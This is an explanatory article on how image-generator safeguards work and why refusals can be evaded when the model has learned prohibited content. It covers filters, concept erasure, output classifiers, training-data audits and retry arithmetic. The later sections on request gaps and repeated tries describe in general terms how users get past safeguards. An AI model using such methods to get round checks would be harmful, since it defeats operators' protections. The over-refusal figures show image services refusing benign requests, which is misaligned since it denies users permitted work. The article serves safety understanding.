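# Why refusals in image generators can be bypassed when the model has learned the prohibited content

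## How does an image generator work, and where can it refuse?

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly taken from the internet, and it can then draw most of the concepts in that collection. A *concept* is anything a person could recognise in a picture, such as an object, an artistic style or a kind of scene. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

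Companies that operate image generators forbid some pictures, such as sexual or politically misleading images of real people. A *refusal* is a decision by some part of the system not to produce such a picture, or not to show it. A *capability* is what the model can produce given some input, whether or not its operator allows it. A model can have a capability that the service around it refuses to provide, so users who bypass the refusal are using a capability the model already had. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* reports that the model, which edits video, can change what people in a video say, and that the company is restricting this capability for now.

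As a harmless example, suppose a company runs an image service that forbids pictures of dogs. The company wrote this rule after training its model on ordinary photographs, many of which included dogs. A user asks for a dog asleep on a red sofa. Knowing what the generator would do with that request without the rule helps show where the rule could take effect.

### From text to picture

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) explain the process using Stable Diffusion, a widely studied example. Its main components are a text encoder, the diffusion model itself, and a pair of networks, one that compresses pictures and one that expands them again.

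The request goes first to the *text encoder*, which turns the words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion typically uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. This training tends to give words with related meanings similar numbers, so "dog" is closer to "puppy" than to "sofa". The diffusion model receives the user's request only as these numbers.

The program then generates a grid of random numbers. This grid is much smaller than the final picture because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. The diffusion model takes the grid and the encoded request and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The program removes some of the predicted noise and passes the result back to the model. Over a few dozen rounds, a rough arrangement of shapes appears, then a recognisable dog on a sofa, then details such as fur and upholstery.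 The model uses the encoded request in every round, through cross-attention layers that connect regions of the picture with words in the request. After the last round, a decoder expands the compressed result into a full-size image.

Different random noise would have produced a different dog on a different sofa. The same request can therefore produce pictures that vary a good deal, and a safeguard has to handle all of them.

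The model learns to predict noise during training. Developers take a captioned photograph, compress it, add a recorded pattern of noise, and have the model predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. They then adjust the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to reduce the squared difference between the added noise and the predicted noise. If the model does this well on thousands of photographs of dogs, its weights contain a lot of information about how dogs look.

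Most diffusion models use a further device, classifier-free guidance, to make the picture follow the request more closely. At each round the model makes two predictions, one with the request and one without it, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde{\Phi}_\theta(z_t, c) = \Phi_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi_\theta(z_t, c) - \Phi_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

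- $z_t$ is the compressed, still noisy image at step $t$. The steps count down from $T$, where the image is pure noise, to 0, where it is finished.
- $c$ is the encoded request, here the numbers for a dog asleep on a red sofa, and $\varnothing$ is an empty request.
- $\Phi_\theta$ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\alpha$ is the guidance scale, a number that the operator or user sets.
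- $\tilde{\Phi}_\theta$, with the tilde, is the combined prediction that the program actually uses.

The difference inside the large brackets is how much the prediction changes when the model is given the request for a dog on a red sofa. If $\alpha$ were 0, the request would have no influence, and the model could produce a plausible picture of anything. If $\alpha$ were 1, the formula would reduce to the ordinary prediction with the request. In practice $\alpha$ is larger than 1, so the program goes past the ordinary prediction in the same direction. For example, if the model predicts 0.2 for one cell of the grid without the request and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale of $\alpha = 3$ gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The resulting picture looks more distinctly like a dog on a red sofa than one made from the ordinary prediction.

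No part of this calculation checks whether the operator permits dogs, so someone has to add a safeguard to enforce that rule. The formula shows roughly where a safeguard can act. It can intervene before the request becomes $c$, change the weights $\theta$, or inspect the finished picture.

### What changes in a chat assistant

Many people now reach image generators through a chat assistant. In some of these systems, a language model interprets the user's request and writes a description for a separate image model. If a user asks for a dog on a sofa and then types "the same again, but at night", the second message does not give the image model enough to work with, so the language model adds the dog and sofa from earlier in the conversation. The description that reaches the image model may then be longer than anything the user typed, and worded quite differently.

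In another arrangement, the model that conducts the conversation also makes the picture. OpenAI moved to this design in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. Its older DALL·E series uses diffusion, whereas the GPT-4o generator is autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025). An autoregressive model predicts each piece of its output from the pieces before it, which is also how language models produce text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents the main advantage as access to everything GPT-4o learned, which lets the generator follow detailed instructions, put legible text into a picture and transform images that the user uploads. Google's Nano Banana 2, whose technical name is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, is comparable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) places it in a family of natively multimodal reasoning models, which are built from the start to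 handle text, images and sound together.

The guidance formula describes diffusion models, and current products may not all use it. OpenAI does not disclose the architecture of its latest image models in their safety documents, but some of their behaviour is public. Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, gives developers one setting for how much the model plans a scene before drawing it and another for visual detail, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

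For the service that forbids dogs, a language model can take the whole conversation into account, decline a request in words, and offer a cat instead. But it also adds a step of interpretation between the user's text and the picture, so a check on the user's latest message may examine something rather different from the description the image model receives.

### Four places for a refusal

The operator can begin by giving the language model written instructions. Before the conversation starts, the service supplies a text that the user does not normally see, and one line of it forbids pictures of dogs. When the user asks for the sleeping dog, the language model apologizes and does not call the image generator. Such an instruction is easy to write, and the operator can change it in minutes. However, the language model processes it as text along with the user's words, so it only makes some responses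 more likely than others, and the image generator can still draw dogs.

A *prompt filter* checks the request before the model generates an image. The crudest kind uses a list of forbidden words. If the list includes "dog", the filter blocks a request for a hot-dog stand but allows one for a beagle. More capable filters use a trained model to estimate how likely a request is to break the rule, and they block everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more requests for dogs, but also more innocent requests. Where users can upload pictures for editing, the filter has to check the picture and the request together. A photograph of an empty basket is unobjectionable, and so is a request to add a sleeping animal, but the combination may well produce a picture of a dog.

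The operator can also train the image model to steer away from dogs. For diffusion models, this is usually called *concept erasure*, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen concept. In Kim and Qi's example of a painter's style, developers retrain the model until its predictions for "Van Gogh" match the original model's predictions for "artist". In the dog service, the word "dog" might then produce what "animal" used to. The user would receive a picture with no error message, perhaps of an indistinct furry creature on a red sofa. Kim and Qi also include methods that leave the weights unchanged and adjust the generation process while it runs, for example by adding a push away from the unwanted concept to the guidance. If a model both converses and draws, developers can also train it to decline.

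Finally, an *output classifier*, a separate model, can estimate whether the finished picture breaks the rules. If its only input is the picture, the wording of the request doesn't affect the result, so it can catch a dog generated from an innocent-looking description. But by the time it blocks the image, the generator has already drawn the dog and the forbidden picture has existed on the operator's computers. Each correct block is therefore direct evidence that the generator can draw the prohibited content.

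*Data filtering* means removing dog photographs from the collection before training. It aims to prevent the model from learning to generate images of dogs, rather than refusing to produce them.

### What OpenAI and Google deploy

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), which documents the model's testing and safeguards, describes a sequence of checks. Before a request goes to the image model, OpenAI runs policy checks based on a language model and refuses requests that fail them. A second system, which the company calls a safety reasoning model, then monitors the text and images that go into the generator and examines the finished picture before the user receives it. This system can block either the input or the picture, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the intention behind a request as well as the content policy.

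If the dog service copied this arrangement, it would check the request for a sleeping dog against its policy, check everything entering the generator, and check the finished picture. The last two checks are not fully independent, because the same monitor does both. A weakness in its training, such as trouble recognizing cartoon dogs, might affect both.

The earliest check the card describes does not fit neatly under either written instructions or prompt filters. OpenAI says special-purpose "safety prompts" block requests before generation begins, which suggests written instructions to a language model that acts as a filter. The corresponding passage in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, from April 2026, describes text classifiers instead. OpenAI may have replaced one technique with the other, or changed only the description. It does present the later system as built on the same foundations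 as the earlier one, and it says it has used image and text classifiers since the original GPT-4o image release.

OpenAI also filters the training data. The Images 2.5 card mentions classifiers that help to prevent or reduce the use of harmful and sensitive material, including explicit content. It doesn't mention training the generator itself to avoid a concept, though OpenAI may well do this without describing it in a card. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well commercial safeguards withstand attack, states that the slightly earlier DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 all combine prompt classifiers and output checks with generators trained to avoid prohibited content. The researchers work at White Circle, a separate company, and give this as background to their experiments rather than as a finding. There is good public documentation of the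 checks around the generator, but not of any such training.

Images 2.6 added short animations, in which the movement or the order of the frames can create a prohibited scene even if every frame would pass inspection as a still. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI therefore introduced controls specific to animations, some of them stricter than those on still pictures, but conceded that such violations remain hard to detect. The article also reports that in OpenAI's own test with 3,077 requests designed to draw out forbidden content, the rate of violating pictures that no safeguard stopped was 1.72% for one version of the model and 2.14% for the other.

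For Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026, Google DeepMind reports extensive filtering and labelling of the training data, safety evaluations, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* page, the results of such exercises helped inform decisions during development. Evaluations and red teaming can lead to better refusals, but they do not block anything themselves. In the card for its video-editing model, Google DeepMind comes closer to describing a refusal mechanism by listing "advanced production filters" among the measures it applied after training. The phrase could refer to filters that examine requests, finished output or both.

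Both companies also add an invisible watermark, SynthID, to the images their models make. The watermark helps people recognise a generated image later, but it does not stop the model from generating prohibited content.

### Hosted services and open weights

The Images 2.5 safeguards depend on OpenAI's control over the computers where the model runs. Images 2.5 is a *hosted service*, which means users can reach its models only through the operator's website or programming interface. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, a developer selects Flare, the faster of the two Images 2.5 models, through OpenAI's programming interface, sends text or pictures, and receives pictures back. OpenAI keeps the weights and decides which checks each request must pass.

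An operator can also respond to patterns across requests. In its Images 2.5 card, OpenAI describes an additional safeguard against biological misuse, in which automated systems and human reviewers examine conversations afterward and the company sometimes suspends accounts with a continuing pattern of abuse. The operator of the dog service could likewise notice that one customer had sent forty variations on the sleeping dog request in an afternoon, then tighten the filter that evening and close the account.

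A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and change, as with Stable Diffusion. If the dog company published its weights, a user could run the model at home, and the request for the sleeping dog would go straight to the text encoder. The company's written instructions would not apply, because they belong to the chat service. The prompt filter and output classifier are separate programs. The company could distribute them with the model, but the user would decide whether to switch them on. Of the four kinds of refusal, only the training that steers the image model away from dogs would necessarily be part of the downloaded file, and the user could train the model further.

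The two forms can overlap. A company may offer an open-weights model as a hosted service with its own filters, while other people run the same model with none. Kharlapenko and colleagues built a similar setup for their experiments. They took a version of FLUX.2, an image model from Black Forest Labs, ran it themselves and attached OpenAI's moderation system to its input and output. They could then make the moderation stricter or more lenient without changing the image model.

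## What does a model learn when prohibited images are in its training data?

Training reduces the squared difference between the noise added to each picture and the noise that the model predicts. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, write this error as an average. In the notation of the guidance formula, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,\,\epsilon,\,t,\,c}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

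Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pictures and their captions $c$, random noise patterns, and steps $t$.

Suppose 3 of every 100 photographs in the dog company's training set show a dog. Those photographs contribute 3 of every 100 terms to the average, and the model can lower that part of the error only by learning how dogs look. The formula does not depend on whether the company allows a picture. Adding the word "forbidden" to the captions of the dog photographs would not help, because the model would learn to associate that word with dogs, and a user could then type it.

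The captions don't have to mention dogs. A photograph captioned "Sunday in the park" may include one, and the model has to predict the noise over the dog as well as over the grass. The company would have to inspect the pictures themselves to find out what its model could have learned, and large training sets contain too many for people to check one by one.

### What audits have found

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to images on the open web. According to 404 Media, Stable Diffusion uses it, and Stability AI funded its development. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory audited the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images,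 while SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000.

A thousand images in five billion is one in five million, but this is a minimum. The researchers examined only a subset of the files, and they used hashing, which compares a short fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of illegal images already on record, so it would miss new or unreported images. They also searched for only one extreme kind of illegal image, so the count leaves out other content an operator might prohibit.

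LAION withdrew the dataset after the audit and published a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Cleaning the list of links could not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted anyone holding training sets derived from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. He also wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly versions that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images.

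Developers' own disclosures are much more general. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) lists the kinds of data used for its FLUX models, including third-party, usage and synthetic data. On filtering, it states that the company takes steps against harmful and illegal content, "including deduplication and regularization of datasets", but gives no amounts. OpenAI's account of the classifiers it uses on the training data for Images 2.5 is about as general.

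Public training sets can be examined more closely, but the share of images found unsafe depends heavily on the definition used. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four automatic safety classifiers over 7.94 million images from public training sets. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them, ShieldGemma 1.72%, the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 2.43%, and LlamaGuard 12.76%. The researchers also tested 1.5 million real web photographs from the MONET collection. None had scored above 0.5 on the collection's own measure of explicit content, but 6.1% were flagged by at least one of the four classifiers. Part of the gap arises because LlavaGuard's categories also include weapons, hate and disasters. Depending on the measure, a developer could honestly describe the same photographs as clean or as 6% unsafe.

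### An experiment on the share of unsafe images

An audit can establish that prohibited pictures are in a training set, but it does not measure how much they affect the model's output. An earlier paper, *Safe Latent Diffusion* by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, linked inappropriate output to unfiltered web data and introduced a set of test prompts to measure such output. Comparing existing models cannot isolate the effect of the training data, because the models also differ in design and size, and companies often keep the data secret.

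Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained one model design, PRX, on seven training sets. PRX has 1.2 billion parameters and uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. They started from 7.94 million captioned images, of which LlavaGuard had classified 96,000 as unsafe. They removed all 96,000 to make one set, and made others by adding repeated copies of the unsafe images or drawing smaller samples. Every model used the same text encoder and trained for the same number of steps.

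The researchers then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 that they call adversarial, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories of unsafe content. LlavaGuard also judged the resulting pictures.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Number of unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
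|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

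In the four large sets, more unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but the increase flattened out. Raising the share of unsafe training images from 0% to 5% added almost 9 percentage points to the share of unsafe outputs, and raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. The researchers fitted a curve to the results and put the halfway point of the increase at 1.2%, the share in the original data. But the curve has four parameters and the experiment tested only four shares, so a good fit is weak evidence of what happens between them.

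On safe prompts, the rate stayed near 1% for every model. With 1,000 safe prompts per model, that is 5 to 15 pictures, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. An ordinary user would notice no difference between the model trained on no unsafe images and the one trained on 829,000. Similarly, customers of the dog service who only ask for sofas might never learn that the model can draw dogs.

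The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the training set held 7.94 million images, and 26.2% when it held one million. Sets of these two sizes gave similar results when they had the same proportion of unsafe images. The smallest set, with 100,000 images, led to a higher rate of unsafe outputs than its proportion would suggest, perhaps because it had too little variety.

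Every model processed about 25.6 million images during training, so a model with only one million images went through each of them about 26 times, compared with about three times for the large set. The 96,000 unsafe images made up a larger share of the smaller set, but they were also repeated far more often. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, even though each unsafe image was repeated twice as often. This supports their explanation, but the test used one model trained once.

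The results also varied by chance when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points. Individual measurements for the 0% model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, with an average of 17.7%. Those for the 1.21% model averaged 21.8% and were never below 20.6%, so the two ranges did not overlap. A larger version of PRX, with 3.6 billion parameters, gave nearly the same rates as the smaller one.

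The effect differed by subject. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data, but including those data raised the rate of unsafe weapons pictures by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and the rate of unsafe nude pictures rose by 1.8 points. The rates for hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the share of unsafe images in the training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a hateful scene may depend more on how ordinary elements relate to each other.

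### Does the model amplify unsafe data?

The paper describes the increase from 1.21% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs as a 17-fold amplification. The arithmetic is correct, but the two percentages measure different things. The 20.6% comes from a test in which 90% of the prompts were adversarial, and a different mix of prompts would have changed it.

For example, if only 10% of prompts were adversarial, the rates in the table would give an expected unsafe share of 0.1 × 22.8% + 0.9 × 0.9%, or about 3.1% of outputs. That is 2.6 times the share in the training data. With safe prompts alone, it would be 0.9%, below the training share. The model trained on no flagged images also produced 16.6% unsafe outputs, so most of the 20.6% would probably have occurred without the 96,000 unsafe images. Their measured contribution is about 4 points, which "17-fold" describes poorly, though it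 is still a substantial effect for such a small part of the training data.

The rates also depend on which classifier is used. For the 0% model, the four classifiers gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3%. All four ranked the models trained on 0%, 1.21% and 5% in the same order, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The classifiers could all make the same mistakes, and their definition of unsafe is much broader than what the law prohibits.

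The seven training sets consisted of synthetic images, largely from FLUX models. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing resources. The company has a commercial interest in how people judge data filtering, although the results are unflattering to developers. In a separate comparison of 17 open-weights models, newer releases tended to produce more unsafe pictures. The team has released its trained models, images and classifications to other researchers, who can check the work.

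### Why unsafe outputs remained at 0%

Friedrich and colleagues changed their explanation for the filtered model's 16.6% rate. In the first version of the paper, dated 27 May 2026, they attributed the rate to the text encoder. Other developers had trained this component earlier on a separate large collection of web data, and the researchers kept its weights fixed. Removing unsafe pictures from the training set therefore did not change the associations the encoder had already learned.

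Suppose the company running the dog service removed every dog photograph from the training data but used a text encoder that had learned from ordinary text. The encoder would still place "beagle" near "puppy", and both near words for other furry animals. If the image model had learned to draw wolves and foxes, it might draw something quite like a beagle when asked for one.

To test the encoder's influence, the researchers trained new models with either the original CLIP or SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had further trained to remove unsafe associations. With no flagged images in the training data, the unsafe rate was 16.6% with the standard encoder, 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP. The drop of about a third from CLIP to SafeCLIP is the fairest measure of the safety training, because the standard encoder differs from both in design. Even with the 96,000 unsafe images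 left in, the SafeCLIP model had a rate of 13.0%, lower than the standard model without them.

The encoder matters, but SafeCLIP did not bring the rate near zero. In the revised paper, Friedrich and colleagues give more weight to the image model itself. They calculated the average difference between the encoder's numbers for safe and unsafe prompts and removed it from the encoded requests. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. This rules out the simple explanation that a single direction in the encoder's numbers stands for "unsafe", but the encoder could still store unsafe associations in a more complicated form.

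Another possibility is that LlavaGuard missed unsafe images in the supposedly clean data. The researchers replied that at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of those images, too few to explain the result. But their main experiment shows that about 1% can matter. Their second test is more persuasive. They kept only images that all four classifiers accepted, retrained the model, and found that 13.6% of its outputs were still unsafe.

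The synthetic pictures do not fully explain the unsafe outputs either, because a model trained on 1.49 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had accepted still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. The researchers did not train a matching model with unsafe photographs included, so they did not measure how the share of unsafe photographs in real data affects the outputs.

Fine-tuning the 0% model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all safe according to the four classifiers, also raised its unsafe rate, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the model became more capable and more realistic in general, which would also make its unsafe pictures easier to recognise. If so, a model may become better at producing unsafe content without new unsafe examples.

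### Combining harmless concepts

The main remaining explanation for prohibited pictures is *composition*, in which a model combines concepts from separate images into a picture unlike any in its training set. For example, a model that has learned dogs from photographs taken in parks and red sofas from furniture catalogues can draw a dog asleep on a red sofa, even if no training image showed one. Harmless concepts can combine into a prohibited picture in the same way. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a child drinking beer.

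*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a clear case with two separate models, one trained on someone's photographs of their dog and the other on oil paintings. At each step of generation, a program combines the two models' predictions. The aim is to produce an oil painting of that dog, though neither training set contains one. The method works only for some pairs of models, and much of the paper is about the conditions under which it works.

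It is hard to establish that a combination of concepts is absent from a large model's training data. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, searched one model's training captions for a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described that scene. For SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, Bradley could not tell which test prompts lay outside the training data.

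Researchers can avoid this problem by making the training data themselves. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They trained a diffusion model on four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The training data had no small blue triangles, but after enough training the model could generate them.

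The ability appeared late and quite suddenly. The model first learned the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from them in one property. At around the 40th pass through the data, it began to draw small blue triangles, which differed in two. Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by the way the success rates for each property multiply. If the model gets the shape and the size right 95% of the time each but the colour only 10% of the time, all three will be right in about 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or 9%, of its pictures. If the colour then improves to 95%, the figure rises to 86%. A test that counts only pictures with every property right could therefore miss an ability until shortly before it becomes reliable.

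In another training set, the only small objects were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. It had not learned size separately from shape, and fine-tuning did not fix this. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a similar weakness. It could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when asked for a coloured panda it tended to change the background or the lighting instead, perhaps because real pandas vary so little.

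In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, a later study of when composition works, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models using four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. When the training data included 11 of the combinations, the models gave the remaining ones the right shape 93% of the time and the right colour 95% of the time. When it included three quarters of them, the models made no errors on the rest. Adding more copies of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results, but adding a greater variety of combinations did.

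The same models were much weaker outside the range of their training data. After learning circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. They also combined some pairs of properties badly. When a request specified both a shape and a number of objects, the models usually drew objects that touched and merged.

If the company running the dog service removed only photographs of dogs on sofas from the training data, the model would still have many examples of dogs and of sofas, and could probably combine them. If the company removed every dog, the model would have no examples of dogs to combine with anything else. Images of wolves and foxes might teach it part of what a dog looks like, but we can't tell how much from experiments with coloured shapes. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept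 Discovery* (2026) suggests that large models may already have learned a wide range of basic concepts, which would make many new requests closer to new combinations than to new concepts.

The number of examples a model needs to learn an ingredient is also uncertain. In one experiment by Okawa and colleagues, about 10 pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour, while learning to change shape took more pictures. They suggest that developers might not need to remove every prohibited image if the number left is below such a threshold. *No Safe Dose* does not test this idea, because its smallest nonzero share of unsafe images was 0.6%, or nearly 48,000 images.

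Composition is a plausible explanation for many of the unsafe pictures from the 0% model. It also fits the results for hate and self-harm, where the rate had little to do with the number of unsafe training images. But Friedrich and colleagues reached this explanation largely by ruling out alternatives, and did not trace individual unsafe pictures back to harmless training images. The SafeCLIP result means that the encoder is also part of the explanation.

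## Why does a refusal leave the ability in place?

A refusal blocks one request or one picture, but the ability to draw the prohibited content is stored in the model's weights. When the dog service declines to draw a dog asleep on a red sofa, those weights don't change. To bypass the refusal, a user only has to find an input that makes the generator draw a dog and that the safeguard fails to recognise.

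This argument applies to every safeguard that works by recognising prohibited requests or images, including word lists, trained filters, output classifiers and models trained to decline. Concept erasure is different because it changes the weights that generate the image, and only experiments can show how much of the capability it removes.

### Two sets of requests

Let $D$ be the set of requests that lead the generator to draw a dog, and $B$ the set of requests that the safeguard blocks. The ban would work perfectly if the two sets were identical. When they differ, the generator still draws a dog for any request in $D$ that is outside $B$, and the service refuses harmless requests that are in $B$ but not in $D$.

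If the safeguard is a list containing only the word "dog", a request for a beagle is in $D$ but not in $B$. The company can add beagles and other breeds to the list. But the generator learned from captions that many people wrote in their own words, so it may draw a dog for a phrase that no one at the company thought of.

A trained filter can also block descriptions that its developers never listed, which makes the gap much smaller. But the company trained the filter to sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones, and it trained the generator to predict noise. Neither process compared $B$ with $D$, so the two sets would match exactly only by coincidence.

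The gap can exist even when the same model both refuses requests and draws the pictures. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained such models to refuse pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for prohibited content. The models refused most requests that used the ordinary word and none of the requests for permitted concepts. When requests used a rare expression for feet, only one of the models ever refused, and a developer who had not thought of that expression could not have tested for it. Refusal rates also differed between training runs.

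The same request may produce a dog on some occasions and not on others. If $d(x)$ is the chance that request $x$ produces a dog and $b(x)$ is the chance that a prompt filter blocks it, the chance of receiving a dog in one try is

$$r(x) = d(x)\,\bigl(1 - b(x)\bigr)$$

For a plain request for a dog, $d$ might be 100% and $b$ 99.9%, so $r$ is 0.1%. For a picture of a family picnic, $d$ might be only 8%, but no sensible filter would block the request, so $r$ is also 8%. In this invented example, a user who asks for a picnic gets a dog far more often than a user who asks for a dog.

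An output classifier blocks only the pictures it detects as dogs, so a rough sketch or a distant silhouette that people would recognise as a dog may still get through.

### The cost of a wider safeguard

The company can reduce the gap by blocking more requests. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 would produce images of dogs. At a high threshold, its filter blocks 150 of those 200 and 20 of the other 9,800. At a lower threshold, it blocks 190 and 490. The lower threshold stops 40 more dog images but also refuses 470 more harmless requests. Harmless requests greatly outnumber forbidden ones, so even a small increase in the rate of mistaken refusals affects many people.

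Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured both kinds of error in image services. They used language models to write 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and sampled 1,800 of them for the main test. They had a language model turn these 1,800 into harmful versions, of which 1,785 passed their checks. The harmful prompts were undisguised requests. The table shows the average refusal rates across nine categories, such as violence, privacy and copyright.

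| Service | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| DALL·E 3, website | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Services that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the two versions of DALL·E 3 used the same filters, with a stricter policy on the website. If so, the stricter policy raised the refusal rate by 19 percentage points for harmful prompts and 33 for benign ones.

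A better filter can both block more harmful prompts and refuse fewer benign ones, while changing the threshold on the same filter reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Through its programming interface, DALL·E 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than FLUX1.1 Pro and only about half as many benign ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to DALL·E 3's text filter, which is based on a language model, whereas FLUX1.1 Pro relied on a check of the finished picture. FLUX1.1 Pro's filter performed poorly in the category of illegal activities, where it refused 72.5% of the benign prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones.

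These rates overstate how often ordinary users meet an unjustified refusal, because the researchers chose benign prompts near the boundary and kept those that another model often refused. The services tested are also older, but newer models still differ widely. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and 44.0% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests. Some of the prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused were neutral.

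An operator could close the gap by accepting only requests from a short menu. If the dog service offered fifty fixed descriptions and inspected every picture before delivery, nobody would receive a picture of a dog, but the service would no longer draw whatever people describe. The gap is hard to avoid in a generator that accepts free text, though it isn't logically necessary.

### How repeated tries add up

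A low success rate in a single try can still become a high rate over many tries. If each try succeeds with probability $r$, it fails with probability $1-r$. If the tries are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-r)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) uses this formula to define how many queries a person needs for a chosen chance of success. For a chance of $\alpha$, the answer is the smallest whole number $n$ that satisfies

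$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

If each independent try succeeds with probability $r$ = 1%, a user needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. With $r$ = 10%, 29 tries are enough, and with $r$ = 0.1% it takes 2,995. When $r$ is small, the number of tries needed is close to $3/r$, so a safeguard that makes $r$ ten times smaller means a determined user needs about ten times as many tries.

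An operator has to consider all its users together. If they make a million attempts a week to generate a picture of a dog and 0.1% succeed, the service produces about 1,000 dog pictures a week, even if most users fail and give up.

The formula holds only if the tries are independent, and they may not be. Suppose 1 in 100 wordings always gets past a filter and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but a user who picks one wording at random and repeats it 299 times has a 1% chance of success, not 95%. A user who tries all 100 wordings once is certain to succeed. Repetition helps only if something relevant changes between tries, such as the noise, the wording or the result of a filter with a random element.

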